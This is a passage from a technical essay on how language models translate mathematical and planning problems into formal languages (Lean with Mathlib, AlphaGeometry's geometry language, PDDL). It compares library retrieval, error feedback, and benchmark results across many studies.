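From this line, a translator can work out that `ZMod` takes a natural number and returns a type. It does not show that `a : ZMod p` is the way to introduce an element a. Mathlib's version of Fermat's little theorem shows this and more:

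```lean
theorem ZMod.pow_card_sub_one_eq_one {p : ℕ} [Fact p.Prime]
    {a : ZMod p} (ha : a ≠ 0) : a ^ (p - 1) = 1
```

The theorem states that if p is prime and a is a nonzero number modulo p, then a raised to the power p − 1 is 1. Wrapping the condition that p is prime in `Fact` and square brackets lets Lean use it automatically, for instance to infer that division is possible in `ZMod p`. The definition of `ZMod` doesn't show this convention, but one example is enough to copy it.

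The example theorems made a large difference on ConNF. Without them, GPT-4.1's score with DRIFT fell from 54.8% to 35.9%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 46.7% to 29.3%. The examples probably also explain how DRIFT could beat the reference definitions even though its search found only about 40% of them. They show how to use the terms and may contain some definitions that the search missed.

DRIFT's results on ConNF call for caution for two reasons. The examples come from the same small library as the test theorems, so some are probably closely related to the theorem the model has to translate. Much of the lead over ordinary retrieval also seems to come from a better search model. When Zhang and colleagues dropped both the examples and the splitting step, and searched with the whole request, GPT-4.1 still scored 46.7%. The "ordinary retrieval" in the table also searches with the whole request,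 but it uses Liu and colleagues' search model and scored only 15.2%.

The experiment required no extra curation, because people had already written the library to check the consistency proof. DRIFT did need English versions of the library's theorems and a search model, which the team trained on Mathlib using four graphics processors. This is encouraging for someone building a library for weak translators, because a good search tool and a few worked examples per definition take little work compared with writing the definitions.

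### Names that do not exist

Instead of searching the library, one can ask a language model to list the entries it needs. *Improving Autoformalization Using Direct Dependency Retrieval* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tried this with five general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Between 21% and 39% of the names a model listed did not exist in Mathlib, depending on the model and the difficulty of the statements. These models are now old, and newer ones presumably list fewer nonexistent names.

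Direct Dependency Retrieval (DDR) trains a language model to read a request and predict which Mathlib names its Lean translation will need. To build the training data, a program extracted the Mathlib names used in Lean translations of more than 500,000 statements. When the trained model proposes names, a program then looks up each one in a sorted index of the library and removes any that don't exist. Even before this check, fewer than 2% of DDR's names were invented.

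A similarity search can return only entries that exist, so it never produces a made-up name. In the same tests, though, the reference translations used at most 9% of the entries it returned, compared with 83–91% of those DDR returned. DDR's lead would probably be smaller on other material, because the test statements came from the same collection as its training data.

Better lists of names did not always lead to better translations. Each model had eight attempts per statement, scored with BEq, the measure on which BEq+ is based. With DDR's names, DeepSeek-R1's scores rose by 7 to 18.5 percentage points across five levels of difficulty, while the other four models' scores changed by between −7.5 and +6 points. Asking a model to list the names itself before translating often lowered its score. On statements of medium difficulty, for example, GPT-4o's score fell from 40% to 34.5%.

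### Building the missing definitions

All of ConNF's requests can be stated with terms from its library. In research mathematics, some of the necessary terms are often missing, as they were for the Hodge conjecture.

*Aria* (Wang, Xie et al., 2025) tries to write both the missing definitions and the statement. It breaks a request into concepts and looks for each one in Mathlib. If it can't find a concept, it breaks that concept into simpler ones and searches again, until all the simplest concepts are in Mathlib. It then writes the missing definitions one at a time, working up from the concepts it found. Whenever Lean rejects a definition, Aria tries again using the error message, up to 16 times.

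On FATE-X, a set of hard algebra problems from PhD exams and research papers, Aria translated 44.0% of the problems correctly, according to its judge. The best competitor, a specialised translation model called Goedel-Formalizer-V2, reached 24.0%, although it had 128 attempts per problem and Aria made only about 18 calls to its language model. The two systems differ in both their models and their access to Mathlib, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference caused the gap.

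Comparing versions of Aria is more informative. It still scored 43.0% on FATE-X without library search, when it had to recall Mathlib's names from memory, but 14.0% without Lean's error messages. *Aria*'s explanation is that a model told that a name doesn't exist can often find the right one by trial and error.

The results were very different for 14 conjectures in homological algebra, where Aria translated six correctly (42.9%) and all its competitors translated none. Aria got none right without library search, and one right without the step that breaks concepts into simpler ones. Fourteen is a small sample, but these statements need several new definitions that build on one another, and a wrong name in an early definition breaks every later one that depends on it.

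One of the conjectures involves regular sequences and systems of parameters. Aria found regular sequences in Mathlib under the name `RingTheory.Sequence.IsRegular`. It found no definition of systems of parameters and wrote one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working on its own, used invented names for both.

Aria goes beyond shallow translation because it writes part of the library itself, and no expert has vetted that part. In one FATE-X problem, it defined "catenary rings" with a condition that the intended definition doesn't have. Wang and colleagues found that this was the only FATE-X failure caused by a faulty new definition, but most of these problems need only two or three layers of concepts.

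Graduate textbooks can go much deeper, and weaker models do very badly on them without a library. Patel and colleagues tested several models on MathAtlas, their collection of textbook entries. The best results were 9.8% of theorem statements and 16.7% of definitions translated correctly. On the roughly 700 entries with the longest chains of prerequisites, no model got more than 2.6% right. All the translators were open models with at most 120 billion parameters, and none could search Mathlib, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. They are more relevant to the safety argument, because they indicate roughly how a weak translator performs on advanced mathematics when nobody supplies the definitions.

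### Library access compared with model strength

Two more studies kept the model fixed and varied its access to the library. *Beyond Compilation* gave GPT-5.2 different combinations of tools on 227 statements from university textbooks. One tool looked up Mathlib names and searched the web, and another returned Lean's error messages.

In the other study, *MathForm*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to translate algebra problems. In some runs the model could search Mathlib, and in some it could revise its translation up to twice, using Lean's error messages and comments from a judge.

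The next table shows their results alongside those for DRIFT and Aria, as percentages of correct translations. The percentages are comparable within a row but not between studies, which used different problems and measures.

| Experiment | Without library search | With library search |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, GPT-4.1 on ConNF | 4.5 | 54.8 |
| DRIFT, GPT-4.1 on ProofNet | 9.4 | 17.4 |
| *Beyond Compilation*, no error messages | 19.8 | 35.2 |
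| *Beyond Compilation*, with error messages | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| *MathForm*, single attempt | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| *MathForm*, with revisions | 40.8 | 48.0 |
| Aria on FATE-X | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Aria on 14 conjectures | 0 | 42.9 |

Library search helped in every row, but only some of the gains were large. The largest were on ConNF, where the models could not rely on memory, and on the conjectures, where they had to build on Mathlib's exact terms. For more familiar mathematics, error messages provided much of the same benefit.

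In *Beyond Compilation*, error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but the judges rejected translations accounting for 22 of those points. A model that revises its statement until Lean accepts it can easily end up with one that means something different. Adding library search to the error messages reduced by 8 points the share of translations that compiled but that the judges rejected.

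None of these experiments compares a small model that has a library with a large one that doesn't. MathForm-8B comes fairly close. Pu and colleagues trained this 8-billion-parameter model on about 367,000 translations that their library-searching system had produced and checked. The model translates without searching Mathlib, so the library affects it only through its training data.

With eight attempts per problem, MathForm-8B translated 72.4% of problems correctly on average across six test sets, according to a judge. The model it was based on scored 17.1%, and the best specialised translator with 32 billion parameters scored 68.4%. But two much larger general models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (76.5%) and Qwen3.7-Plus (83.4%), did better without special training for the task.

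MathForm-8B was weak mostly in combinatorics. On FATE-M, the easiest of three algebra sets, it scored 97.3% and beat both general models. On combinatorics problems it scored 47%, up from 7% before its training, while the general models scored 81% and 87%. It may have trailed them there because combinatorics problems often describe a situation, such as guests around a table, that the translator has to decide how to represent, whereas algebra problems tend to use standard concepts that have names in Mathlib.

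*Beyond Compilation* also tested two general models from 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with no tools and one attempt. The judge accepted 83.3% of the statements from each, compared with 57.7% from GPT-5.2 with all its tools and 10–14% from three specialised translators. The textbooks are publicly available, so the newer models' training data may have included the statements. Even so, on this kind of mathematics a stronger model without library search clearly beat a weaker one with it.

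The true figures for the two new models are probably higher than 83.3%. When AI models reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that the judge had rejected, they found translation errors in only 4. We should expect this when translators become more reliable than their judges. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of a translator's output is wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct, but if only 1% is wrong, just 8% are.

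The evidence is mixed on the prediction that weak models gain more from a library. On ProofNet, GPT-4.1 had the lowest score without retrieval and gained 8 points from DRIFT, while Claude Opus 4 had the highest and gained 2. In the DDR experiments, Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialised model with 7 billion parameters, improved from 105 to 128 correct translations out of 300 when given DDR's names. A stronger specialised model improved only from 180 to 183.

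But on DDR's main test sets, DeepSeek-R1 gained more from the same names (7 to 18.5 points) than Liu and colleagues' specialised translator did (1 to 12). The translator had learned to work with full entries rather than bare names, which may have held it back. Still, a model has to be fairly capable to make good use of a definition it has never seen. A more direct test would compare a small model that has the ConNF library with a current frontier model that doesn't.

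### Effects on the judge and the solver

Definitions can also help with checking translations. Aria's judge looks up every Mathlib term in a translation and reads its definition before deciding. Wang and colleagues compared it with a similar judge that used the same language model but did not see the definitions. On 69 FATE-X translations that experts had labelled, Aria's judge was 89.9% accurate and the other judge was 71.0% accurate. Of the 17 translations that were wrong, Aria's judge accepted 5 and the other judge accepted 14.

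One of these translations was about the quaternion group, which has eight elements. It used `QuaternionGroup 1`, which in Mathlib is a cyclic group with four elements, instead of `QuaternionGroup 2`. The name looks right, so a judge that relies on it would miss the error.

The solver, however, can perform worse when the library is unfamiliar. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 150 exercises from the Lean companion to *Analysis I*, a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. The companion builds many basic concepts from scratch, with definitions that differ from Mathlib's. *TaoBench* paired each exercise with an equivalent version in Mathlib's terms and gave both versions to programs that search for proofs.

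The specialised provers' solve rate was on average about 26 percentage points lower with Tao's definitions than with Mathlib's. With 128 attempts at each exercise, the best prover solved 109 of the Mathlib versions and 74 of Tao's. The general models' solve rates fell less, by between 13 and 23 points.

Preparing the Mathlib versions was difficult too. The team used GPT-5.1 to convert the exercises, and at first only about 60% of its output compiled. Most errors came from differences between Tao's definitions and Mathlib's. With web search, about 90% compiled. The team then added repeated rounds of correction using Lean and an automatic equivalence check, but human experts still found problems in 33 of the 150 results. The exercises were already in Lean, so the model only had to restate them using Mathlib's definitions, with no vague English to interpret.

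The ConNF results suggest that someone who writes a new library to keep the translator simple can teach a model to write statements in it with a handful of definitions and examples. The TaoBench results suggest that a solver trained on Mathlib would then prove fewer of those statements than if they used Mathlib's definitions, unless its developers also train it on the new library or prove enough theorems to connect the new definitions to Mathlib's.

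## AlphaGeometry: a small language for olympiad geometry

AlphaGeometry, a program from Google DeepMind, proves theorems in plane geometry. Its developers chose a small language first and trained the solver only on that language, so the solver did not face an unfamiliar library, unlike the provers in TaoBench. They tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain that stating most of these problems in Lean would have required a lot of groundwork, so they adapted a language from earlier geometry programs.

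### Nine relations

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, list the nine basic relations of this language:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `cong a b c d` | AB and CD have the same length |
| `perp a b c d` | AB is perpendicular to CD |
| `para a b c d` | AB is parallel to CD |
| `coll a b c` | A, B and C lie on one line |
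| `cyclic a b c d` | A, B, C and D lie on one circle |
| `eqangle a b c d e f g h` | AB meets CD at the same angle as EF meets GH |
| `eqratio a b c d e f g h` | AB is as many times as long as CD as EF is as long as GH (equal ratios) |
| `aconst a b c d x` | the angle between AB and CD is x |
| `rconst a b c d y` | AB : CD = y |

All nine are about points. A line is written as a pair of points on it, and a point X lies on the circle with centre D through H if `cong d x d h` holds.

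The first problem of IMO 2008 shows how a translation works. Let H be the orthocentre of an acute triangle ABC, which is the point where its altitudes meet. Draw the circle through H whose centre is the midpoint of BC. It meets the line BC at two points, A₁ and A₂. The same construction on CA gives B₁ and B₂, and on AB it gives C₁ and C₂. The task is to show that all six points lie on one circle. In slightly simplified notation, with one new point per line, this becomes:

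```
a b c
h  : perp a h b c     perp b h c a
d  : coll d b c       cong d b d c
e  : coll e c a       cong e c e a
f  : coll f a b       cong f a f b
a1 : coll a1 b c      cong d a1 d h
a2 : coll a2 b c      cong d a2 d h
b1 : coll b1 c a      cong e b1 e h
b2 : coll b2 c a      cong e b2 e h
c1 : coll c1 a b      cong f c1 f h
c2 : coll c2 a b      cong f c2 f h
?    cyclic a1 a2 b1 b2
```

The first line introduces the triangle, and the second places H on two of the altitudes. The third places D on line BC, equally far from B and C, so D is the midpoint of BC. The next two lines define E and F in the same way. The line for A₁ places it on BC, as far from D as H is, so A₁ is on the circle centered at D that passes through H. The remaining points are defined similarly.

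The question mark introduces the goal. Since `cyclic` takes four points, this goal covers only part of the claim. A second goal, `cyclic a1 a2 b1 c1`, covers the rest, because C₁ and C₂ are interchangeable.

The translator needs to know school geometry for this, but not Lean. It has to omit the condition that the triangle is acute, because none of the nine relations can express it. The omission is harmless here because the theorem holds for every triangle. The translator can also omit the condition that A₁ and A₂ are different points, because the original AlphaGeometry always treats points with different names as different.

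Other omissions change the problem. The first problem of IMO 2004 is to prove that a certain point P lies between B and C, but the translated goal is only that the three points are on one line. AlphaGeometry can't detect this difference. It proved the translated goal and found that one of the premises was unnecessary, but as Trinh and colleagues note, its result does not guarantee that P is between B and C.

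### A solver trained without human text

The solver has two parts, a deduction engine and a small language model. The engine applies geometric rules to the premises, adds the conclusions to its list of facts, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new. It also does algebra with angles, lengths and ratios. For example, it can deduce that b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, since 2b and 2d both equal a + c.

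Many proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. In Trinh and colleagues' example, AB = AC and the goal is to show that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine fails to find a proof, so the language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The sides of triangle ABD then equal the corresponding sides of triangle ACD, so the engine can finish the proof.

The model learned to make such suggestions from artificial problems. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, and the engine deduced whatever it could from them. For each conclusion, the program traced which premises the proof had used. If the proof relied on points that weren't needed to state the conclusion, those points became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million different theorems, about 9 million of them with added points.

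The model has 151 million parameters and a vocabulary of 757 words. It was never trained on English text or on problems written by people, so it is a good example of what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind when they named theorem proving as a task for systems without human models.

Despite this lack of general knowledge, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO problems, compared with 14 for the engine alone and 15 for the engine with GPT-4 suggesting the extra points. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that HAGeo, a later system with no language model, solved 25 of the same problems by adding points at random and 28 by choosing them with heuristics.

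The language models in AlphaGeometry2, the successor, use the architecture of Gemini, Google's general model, and some were first trained on mathematical text. But Chervonyi and colleagues found that one of these pretrained models, used on its own, solved about as many IMO problems as a model trained only on geometry.

### Extending the language

The original language could express 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, by Chervonyi and colleagues' count. Trinh and colleagues give a figure of 75%, but they exclude problems that mix geometry with combinatorics. AlphaGeometry2 raised coverage to 88% with several additions:

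- **Questions that ask for a value.** "Find the angle between AB and CD" becomes `acompute a b c d`.
- **Linear equations.** The geometry problem of IMO 2024, for instance, asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°.
- **Moving points.** `? coll a * * : x` means that A stays on a fixed line while X moves.
- **Points with more than two conditions.** In the translation above, each point has at most two. This is not enough for a triangle whose incentre I also satisfies IA = 2·IB.

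The last addition made it harder to produce the numerical diagram that the solver needs. A program can draw the points one after another if each has at most two conditions, but there is no general method for points with three or more, and people usually had to help. Chervonyi and colleagues therefore wrote another program that starts from a rough guess and adjusts the coordinates until every condition holds. It found diagrams for 43 of 44 problems.

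The remaining 12% of problems involve three-dimensional geometry, inequalities, non-linear equations or an unspecified number of points. Adding inequalities would require both a new symbol and rules for the engine to reason about them. Chervonyi and colleagues list about 80 candidate rules, on topics such as the order of points on a line and whether a polygon is convex, but did not include them in the system. Lean users, by contrast, can already state an inequality between two lengths using Mathlib, although proving it may be hard.

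### Translating the problems automatically

At IMO 2024, experts translated the problems for AlphaGeometry by hand, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Chervonyi and colleagues then tried to automate this step with Gemini. They translated several dozen problems themselves and put them in the prompt as examples. Gemini produced five translations of each new problem, then combined them into one in a sixth call.

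This worked for 33 of the 44 problems the extended language can express, which left 11 for people to translate. Counting the six problems it cannot express, Gemini translated 66% of all 50. It made almost no mistakes on the easier problems. The figure may somewhat overstate Gemini's ability, because Trinh and colleagues had already published translations of 30 IMO problems, which Gemini could have seen in training.

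Translation can be difficult even into a language with so few relations. Chervonyi and colleagues point out that it often involves reformulating the problem, which takes background knowledge and problem-solving skill. In the third problem of IMO 2014, for example, the goal is to prove that the line BD is tangent to the circle through T, S and H, where H is on BD. The language has no basic relation for "tangent". A translator can introduce the circle's centre O and change the goal to proving that OH is perpendicular to BD, but only if it knows that a tangent is perpendicular to the radius. AlphaGeometry has ready-made constructions for some common notions, such as the centroid, and each of these saves the translator a reformulation.

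### LeanEuclid and the facts in a diagram

*Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (Murphy, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LeanEuclid, which uses automated reasoning to supply facts that people read off a diagram. For example, in his first proposition, Euclid constructs an equilateral triangle on a given segment. He draws two circles and uses a point where they cross, but never proves that they cross. Readers can see this in the diagram, but a formal proof needs a justification.

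LeanEuclid is built on System E, a formal model of how Euclid reasons with diagrams. When a step depends on an unstated fact, such as that the circles cross, an automatic solver tries to prove it, so someone translating a proof only has to translate the steps Euclid wrote down. Murphy and colleagues formalized 173 theorems and their proofs by hand, 48 of them from the first book of Euclid's *Elements* and the rest from a collection of easier problems.

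They then asked GPT-4 to translate the theorem statements. With five examples in the prompt, it translated 18.9% correctly, and a version that was also given the diagrams translated 21.0% correctly. Without examples, the figures were 2.8% and 4.2%. These results date from January 2024 and are a poor guide to current models. They also aren't comparable with Gemini's 33 out of 44, because the models, problems and number of examples differed.

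The explanation Murphy and colleagues suggest is still relevant. The designers of System E wanted a language for proofs, not for statements. It has relations such as `between` and `sameSide`, which Euclid almost never mentions explicitly, and it can refer to angles and triangles only through their points. This makes statements long, and each extra condition is another chance to make a mistake. A short list of terms doesn't help a translator much if they don't match the words in the request.

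A restricted language did make translations easier to check. LeanEuclid's checker works much like BEq+, but with rules made for geometry. In a sample of 86 translations, people judged all 16 it accepted to be correct, along with only three of the 70 it rejected.

### A small language in front of Mathlib

*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines GeoIR, a compact language for plane geometry, with Lean, a broad one. A language model writes the problem in GeoIR, and an ordinary program translates this into Lean using a fixed table. Almost everything in the table corresponds to a term in Mathlib. If Mathlib changes, someone can update the table and rerun the program.

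They tested this with seven language models on 200 problems. The next table gives the percentage of statements that Lean accepted. For the last column, each model could revise its GeoIR version up to four times after error messages or comments from a judge.

| Model | Lean directly | GeoIR, one attempt | GeoIR with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 71.5 | 64.5 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 55.0 | 97.5 | 100 |
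| GLM-5.2 | 51.5 | 97.5 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0 | 98.5 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.0 | 85.0 | 97.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 8.5 | 57.5 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.0 | 81.0 | 92.5 |
| Average | 36.6 | 83.1 | 96.7 |

With revisions, the three models that did worst in Lean gained about 85 points each, and the other four gained between 21.5 and 51. We would expect this pattern if the argument for curation is right, and it is much clearer here than in the experiments with dependency retrieval.

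However, the three models are weak only at writing Lean geometry from memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on average than the specialised translators in Pu and colleagues' tests, which also covered other kinds of mathematics. GeoIR seems mainly to have replaced knowledge of Lean and Mathlib, and the models still had to understand the problems. The comparison is also a little unfair to Lean, because the prompt for direct translation did not include Mathlib's geometry definitions.

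Lean can accept a statement that does not faithfully translate the problem. Three experts reviewed the 200 statements from Claude Opus 4.8 and judged 157 faithful. The project's solver, GeoProver, then found counterexamples to 22 of those 157. That leaves at most 135 faithful statements, or 67.5%, from one of the strongest translators in the test. The weaker models' statements received no similar review.

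The set included 43 IMO problems. GeoProver proved 29 of the statements and refuted the other 14, which experts then had to repair. Most of the 14 lacked an assumption that a human reader would take for granted. In Problem 2 of IMO 2007, ABCD is a parallelogram, but the translation required only that opposite sides be parallel. This allows all four corners to lie on one line, in which case the theorem is false. Experts fixed the statement by adding the condition that A, B and D are not on one line.

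AlphaGeometry's language comes from a tradition of trying to build such assumptions in, so its translators can usually leave them unstated. Translators using Lean have to write each one down, and experts can overlook a missing one. But they can also write `Sbtw ℝ B P C` in Lean to require that P is strictly between B and C, the condition omitted from AlphaGeometry's version of the 2004 problem. I expect the narrow language to be safer for a weak translator on ordinary problems about lines and circles, and riskier when a problem depends on the order or position of points.

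### General systems since 2025

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, which describes Google DeepMind's Lean-based prover AlphaProof, reports that in 2024 Mathlib lacked so much geometry, including incircles, that many olympiad questions were impractical even to state. The team therefore used AlphaGeometry2 for those questions. *Euclean* (2026) later stated 768 competition problems and 177,597 others in standard Mathlib.

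General language models can now solve olympiad geometry without any formal language. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that models from Google and OpenAI each solved the first five of the six problems at IMO 2025. Problem 2 was the geometry problem. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, a model from the Chinese company RedNote solved all six problems in 2026, including a geometry problem.

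Working in the specialized language is still fast. AlphaGeometry2 solved the 2025 geometry problem in 20 seconds, starting from the English text, while Gemini's general model worked within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. Geometry tools also still help general models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GeoProver proved 73 of 231 statements when it could convert geometry into polynomial equations and pass them to computer algebra programs. It proved 29 without the algebra programs and 19 with neither the programs nor the conversion.

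But solving olympiad geometry problems no longer requires the special language. After the 14 repairs, GeoProver with GPT-5.6-Sol proved all 43 of the older IMO problems and the one from 2026, and Lean checked every proof. AlphaGeometry's proofs have no such check, and HAGeo's developers were worried enough about errors in them that they had an IMO gold medallist check their own system's proofs by hand.

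AlphaGeometry keeps one clear advantage for the safety argument, because its solver was trained only on artificial geometry problems. GPT-5.6-Sol is a general model trained on text by and about people, so using it as the solver would lose the separation that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, even with a very simple translator in front of it.

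## Planning problems with and without a domain model written by people

AlphaGeometry's designers built a small language for one field, while experts in automated planning can follow a standard pattern to build one for each new field. They list the facts that can be true in some setting, such as a warehouse, and the actions that change those facts. A *planner* then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Classical planners are ordinary search programs that use no training data, so as solvers they fit the safety argument at least as well as AlphaGeometry.

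The standard format for planning problems is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. It splits each problem into a domain file, which defines the possible facts and actions, and a problem file, which gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. People can write the domain file once and leave only the problem file to the translator, or the translator can write both. Researchers have tried both arrangements with language models.

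### Two files for three blocks

Suppose someone tells a robot arm, "The red and green blocks are on the table, and the blue block is on the red one. Build a tower with green at the bottom, red in the middle and blue on top." The domain file below is lightly edited from one in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024).

```lisp
; DOMAIN FILE: an expert writes all of this once
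(define (domain blocksworld)
  (:predicates (on ?b ?c) (on-table ?b) (clear ?b) (holding ?b) (arm-empty))
  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?b)
    :precondition (and (arm-empty) (on-table ?b) (clear ?b))
    :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (arm-empty))
                 (not (on-table ?b)) (not (clear ?b))))
  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?b)
    :precondition (holding ?b)
    :effect (and (on-table ?b) (clear ?b) (arm-empty) (not (holding ?b))))
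  (:action stack
    :parameters (?b ?c)
    :precondition (and (holding ?b) (clear ?c))
    :effect (and (on ?b ?c) (clear ?b) (arm-empty)
                 (not (holding ?b)) (not (clear ?c))))
  (:action unstack
    :parameters (?b ?c)
    :precondition (and (arm-empty) (clear ?b) (on ?b ?c))
    :effect (and (holding ?b) (clear ?c) (not (arm-empty))
                 (not (clear ?b)) (not (on ?b ?c)))))
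```

The names with question marks stand for any block. A block is `clear` if nothing is on top of it and the arm isn't holding it. The arm can perform an action only if the preconditions are true, and the effects then make some facts true and others false. Nothing in this file mentions a particular block, so it works for every request about stacking. The problem file is different each time:

```lisp
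; PROBLEM FILE: the translator writes this for each request
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)                                 ; never changes
  (:objects red blue green)                             ; changes
  (:init (on-table red) (on-table green) (on blue red)  ; changes, in the request
         (clear blue) (clear green) (arm-empty))        ; changes, left unsaid
  (:goal (and (on red green) (on blue red))))           ; changes
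```

The shortest plan has six steps. The arm takes the blue block off the red one, puts it on the table, picks up the red block, stacks it on the green one, picks up the blue block and stacks it on the red one.

The domain file contains 27 preconditions and effects, and the problem file contains eight facts. If a translator gets each of these right 99% of the time, independently, it gets all 35 right 70% of the time and the eight facts in the problem file right 92% of the time. At 90% accuracy per item, the figures are 3% and 43%.

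Three of the six starting facts are missing from the English request. A planner treats any fact not in the starting state as false, so if the translator omits one of the three, no plan exists, and the failure is at least visible. It is worse if the translator adds `(clear red)`, perhaps by listing every block as clear. The planner can then pick up the red block with the blue one still on it and place both on the green block, which reaches the goal in two steps. The domain file doesn't prevent this because it restricts the actions, not the starting state. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, made this kind of mistake in one of Huang and Zhang's examples.

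### GPT-4 with the domain file supplied

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this division of labour. For each of seven domains, people supplied the domain file and one example of an English request with its problem file. GPT-4 wrote the problem file for each new request, the Fast Downward planner searched for a plan, and GPT-4 translated the plan into English.

This system succeeded on 97 of 140 tasks. GPT-4 planning alone, given an example plan, produced correct plans for 24. The difference was greatest in a domain about mixing cocktails, where the system solved all 20 tasks and GPT-4 alone solved none. GPT-4's own plans reused shot glasses without cleaning them.

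Without the example, the system solved nothing in any domain. The prompts that Liu and colleagues print do not include the domain file, so GPT-4 could only guess the names of the facts. In one case it wrote `empty` where the domain file had `arm-empty`. As with `ZMod` in Mathlib, a single example was enough to show how to use the terms.

### Files that a planner accepts but that mean something else

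Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) object that earlier work, including *LLM+P*, mainly checked whether a planner could solve the generated problem file. A translator could pass that test with a file unrelated to the request. Their benchmark, *Planetarium*, therefore compares each generated file with a trusted one.

The comparison has to allow for different ways of writing the same problem. In the three-block example, the goal could also state that green is on the table, blue is clear and the arm is empty, because all three follow from the rest. Planetarium first adds to the goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then turns each file into a network of objects and facts, and checks whether some renaming of the objects makes the two networks identical. If the request is only for "a tower of height 3", any choice of blocks counts as correct.

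A planner could solve 94.4% of the files that GPT-4o wrote with the domain file in its prompt, but only 24.8% of the files were correct. The best score, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller open model that Zuo and colleagues trained on the benchmark's examples. Training took about 15 hours on two graphics processors. It also improved the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Many errors had little to do with misunderstanding the request. Planetarium's blocks domain file doesn't divide objects into types, but many versions online do, and the models often added types anyway. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues didn't count this mistake. A vetted domain file only helps if the translator follows it over what it learned in training.

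Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave three models the domain file and up to three attempts per problem, with feedback from a planner and from a language model judge. The table shows the percentage of files with the right meaning. AutoPlanBench is another collection of problems. These results cover the same three domains as Planetarium, and each percentage is based on up to 60 problems.

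| Model | Planetarium | Planetarium, one example | AutoPlanBench | AutoPlanBench, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7 | 41.7 | 84.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The strong models hardly need help here. GPT-4.1-mini did much better on AutoPlanBench than on Planetarium, probably because of how the requests are worded. AutoPlanBench's requests state the facts in the reference file one at a time. Planetarium also includes summaries, such as a request to turn every tower upside down, which require the translator to work out the final arrangement before writing the goal.

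Without an example, GPT-5.5 matched the reference file in 7% of problems with quantities and durations, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 25%. These figures come from a stricter comparison that rejects some correct files. On Planetarium, all the files from Claude Opus 4.7 had the right meaning, but this comparison accepted only 77% of them. The low scores may therefore be due more to the comparison than to the models.

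### Small models trained for fixed domains

A small model can learn to write problem files if the domains and the style of English stay the same. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four models on 13 domains with fixed domain files. They then checked how often the planner's results for the model's file and the reference file agreed, usually by comparing the two plans.

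| Model | Before training | After training | With planner feedback as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 80.1 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.6 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 33.9 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 38.3 | 30.5 | 38.4 |

With its planner and curated domain file, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama translator also beat much larger models that are far more capable in general but planned without these tools. On package-delivery problems, the planner succeeded with 78% of the translator's files, while Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2 solved 56% and 42% by writing plans directly.

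However, Jiang and colleagues generated all the English from fixed templates, without paraphrasing, so the model mainly had to learn to reverse the templates. Results were also worse on larger problems, with agreement of only about 42% on those with about 40 objects, even with planner feedback. The largest of the four models got worse with training, so the method isn't reliable for every model.

### When the model writes the domain file too

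Huang and Zhang had models write both files from descriptions of each domain in several styles. The most explicit style lists every precondition and effect in English, so a person has essentially already written the domain file. The natural style summarizes the rules and leaves out whatever a human reader would infer. The table shows how many problems out of 100 led to a correct plan.

| Model | Blocks, explicit | Blocks, natural | Deliveries, explicit | Deliveries, natural |
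|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 60 | 13 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 68 | 47 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 81 | 64 | 9 |

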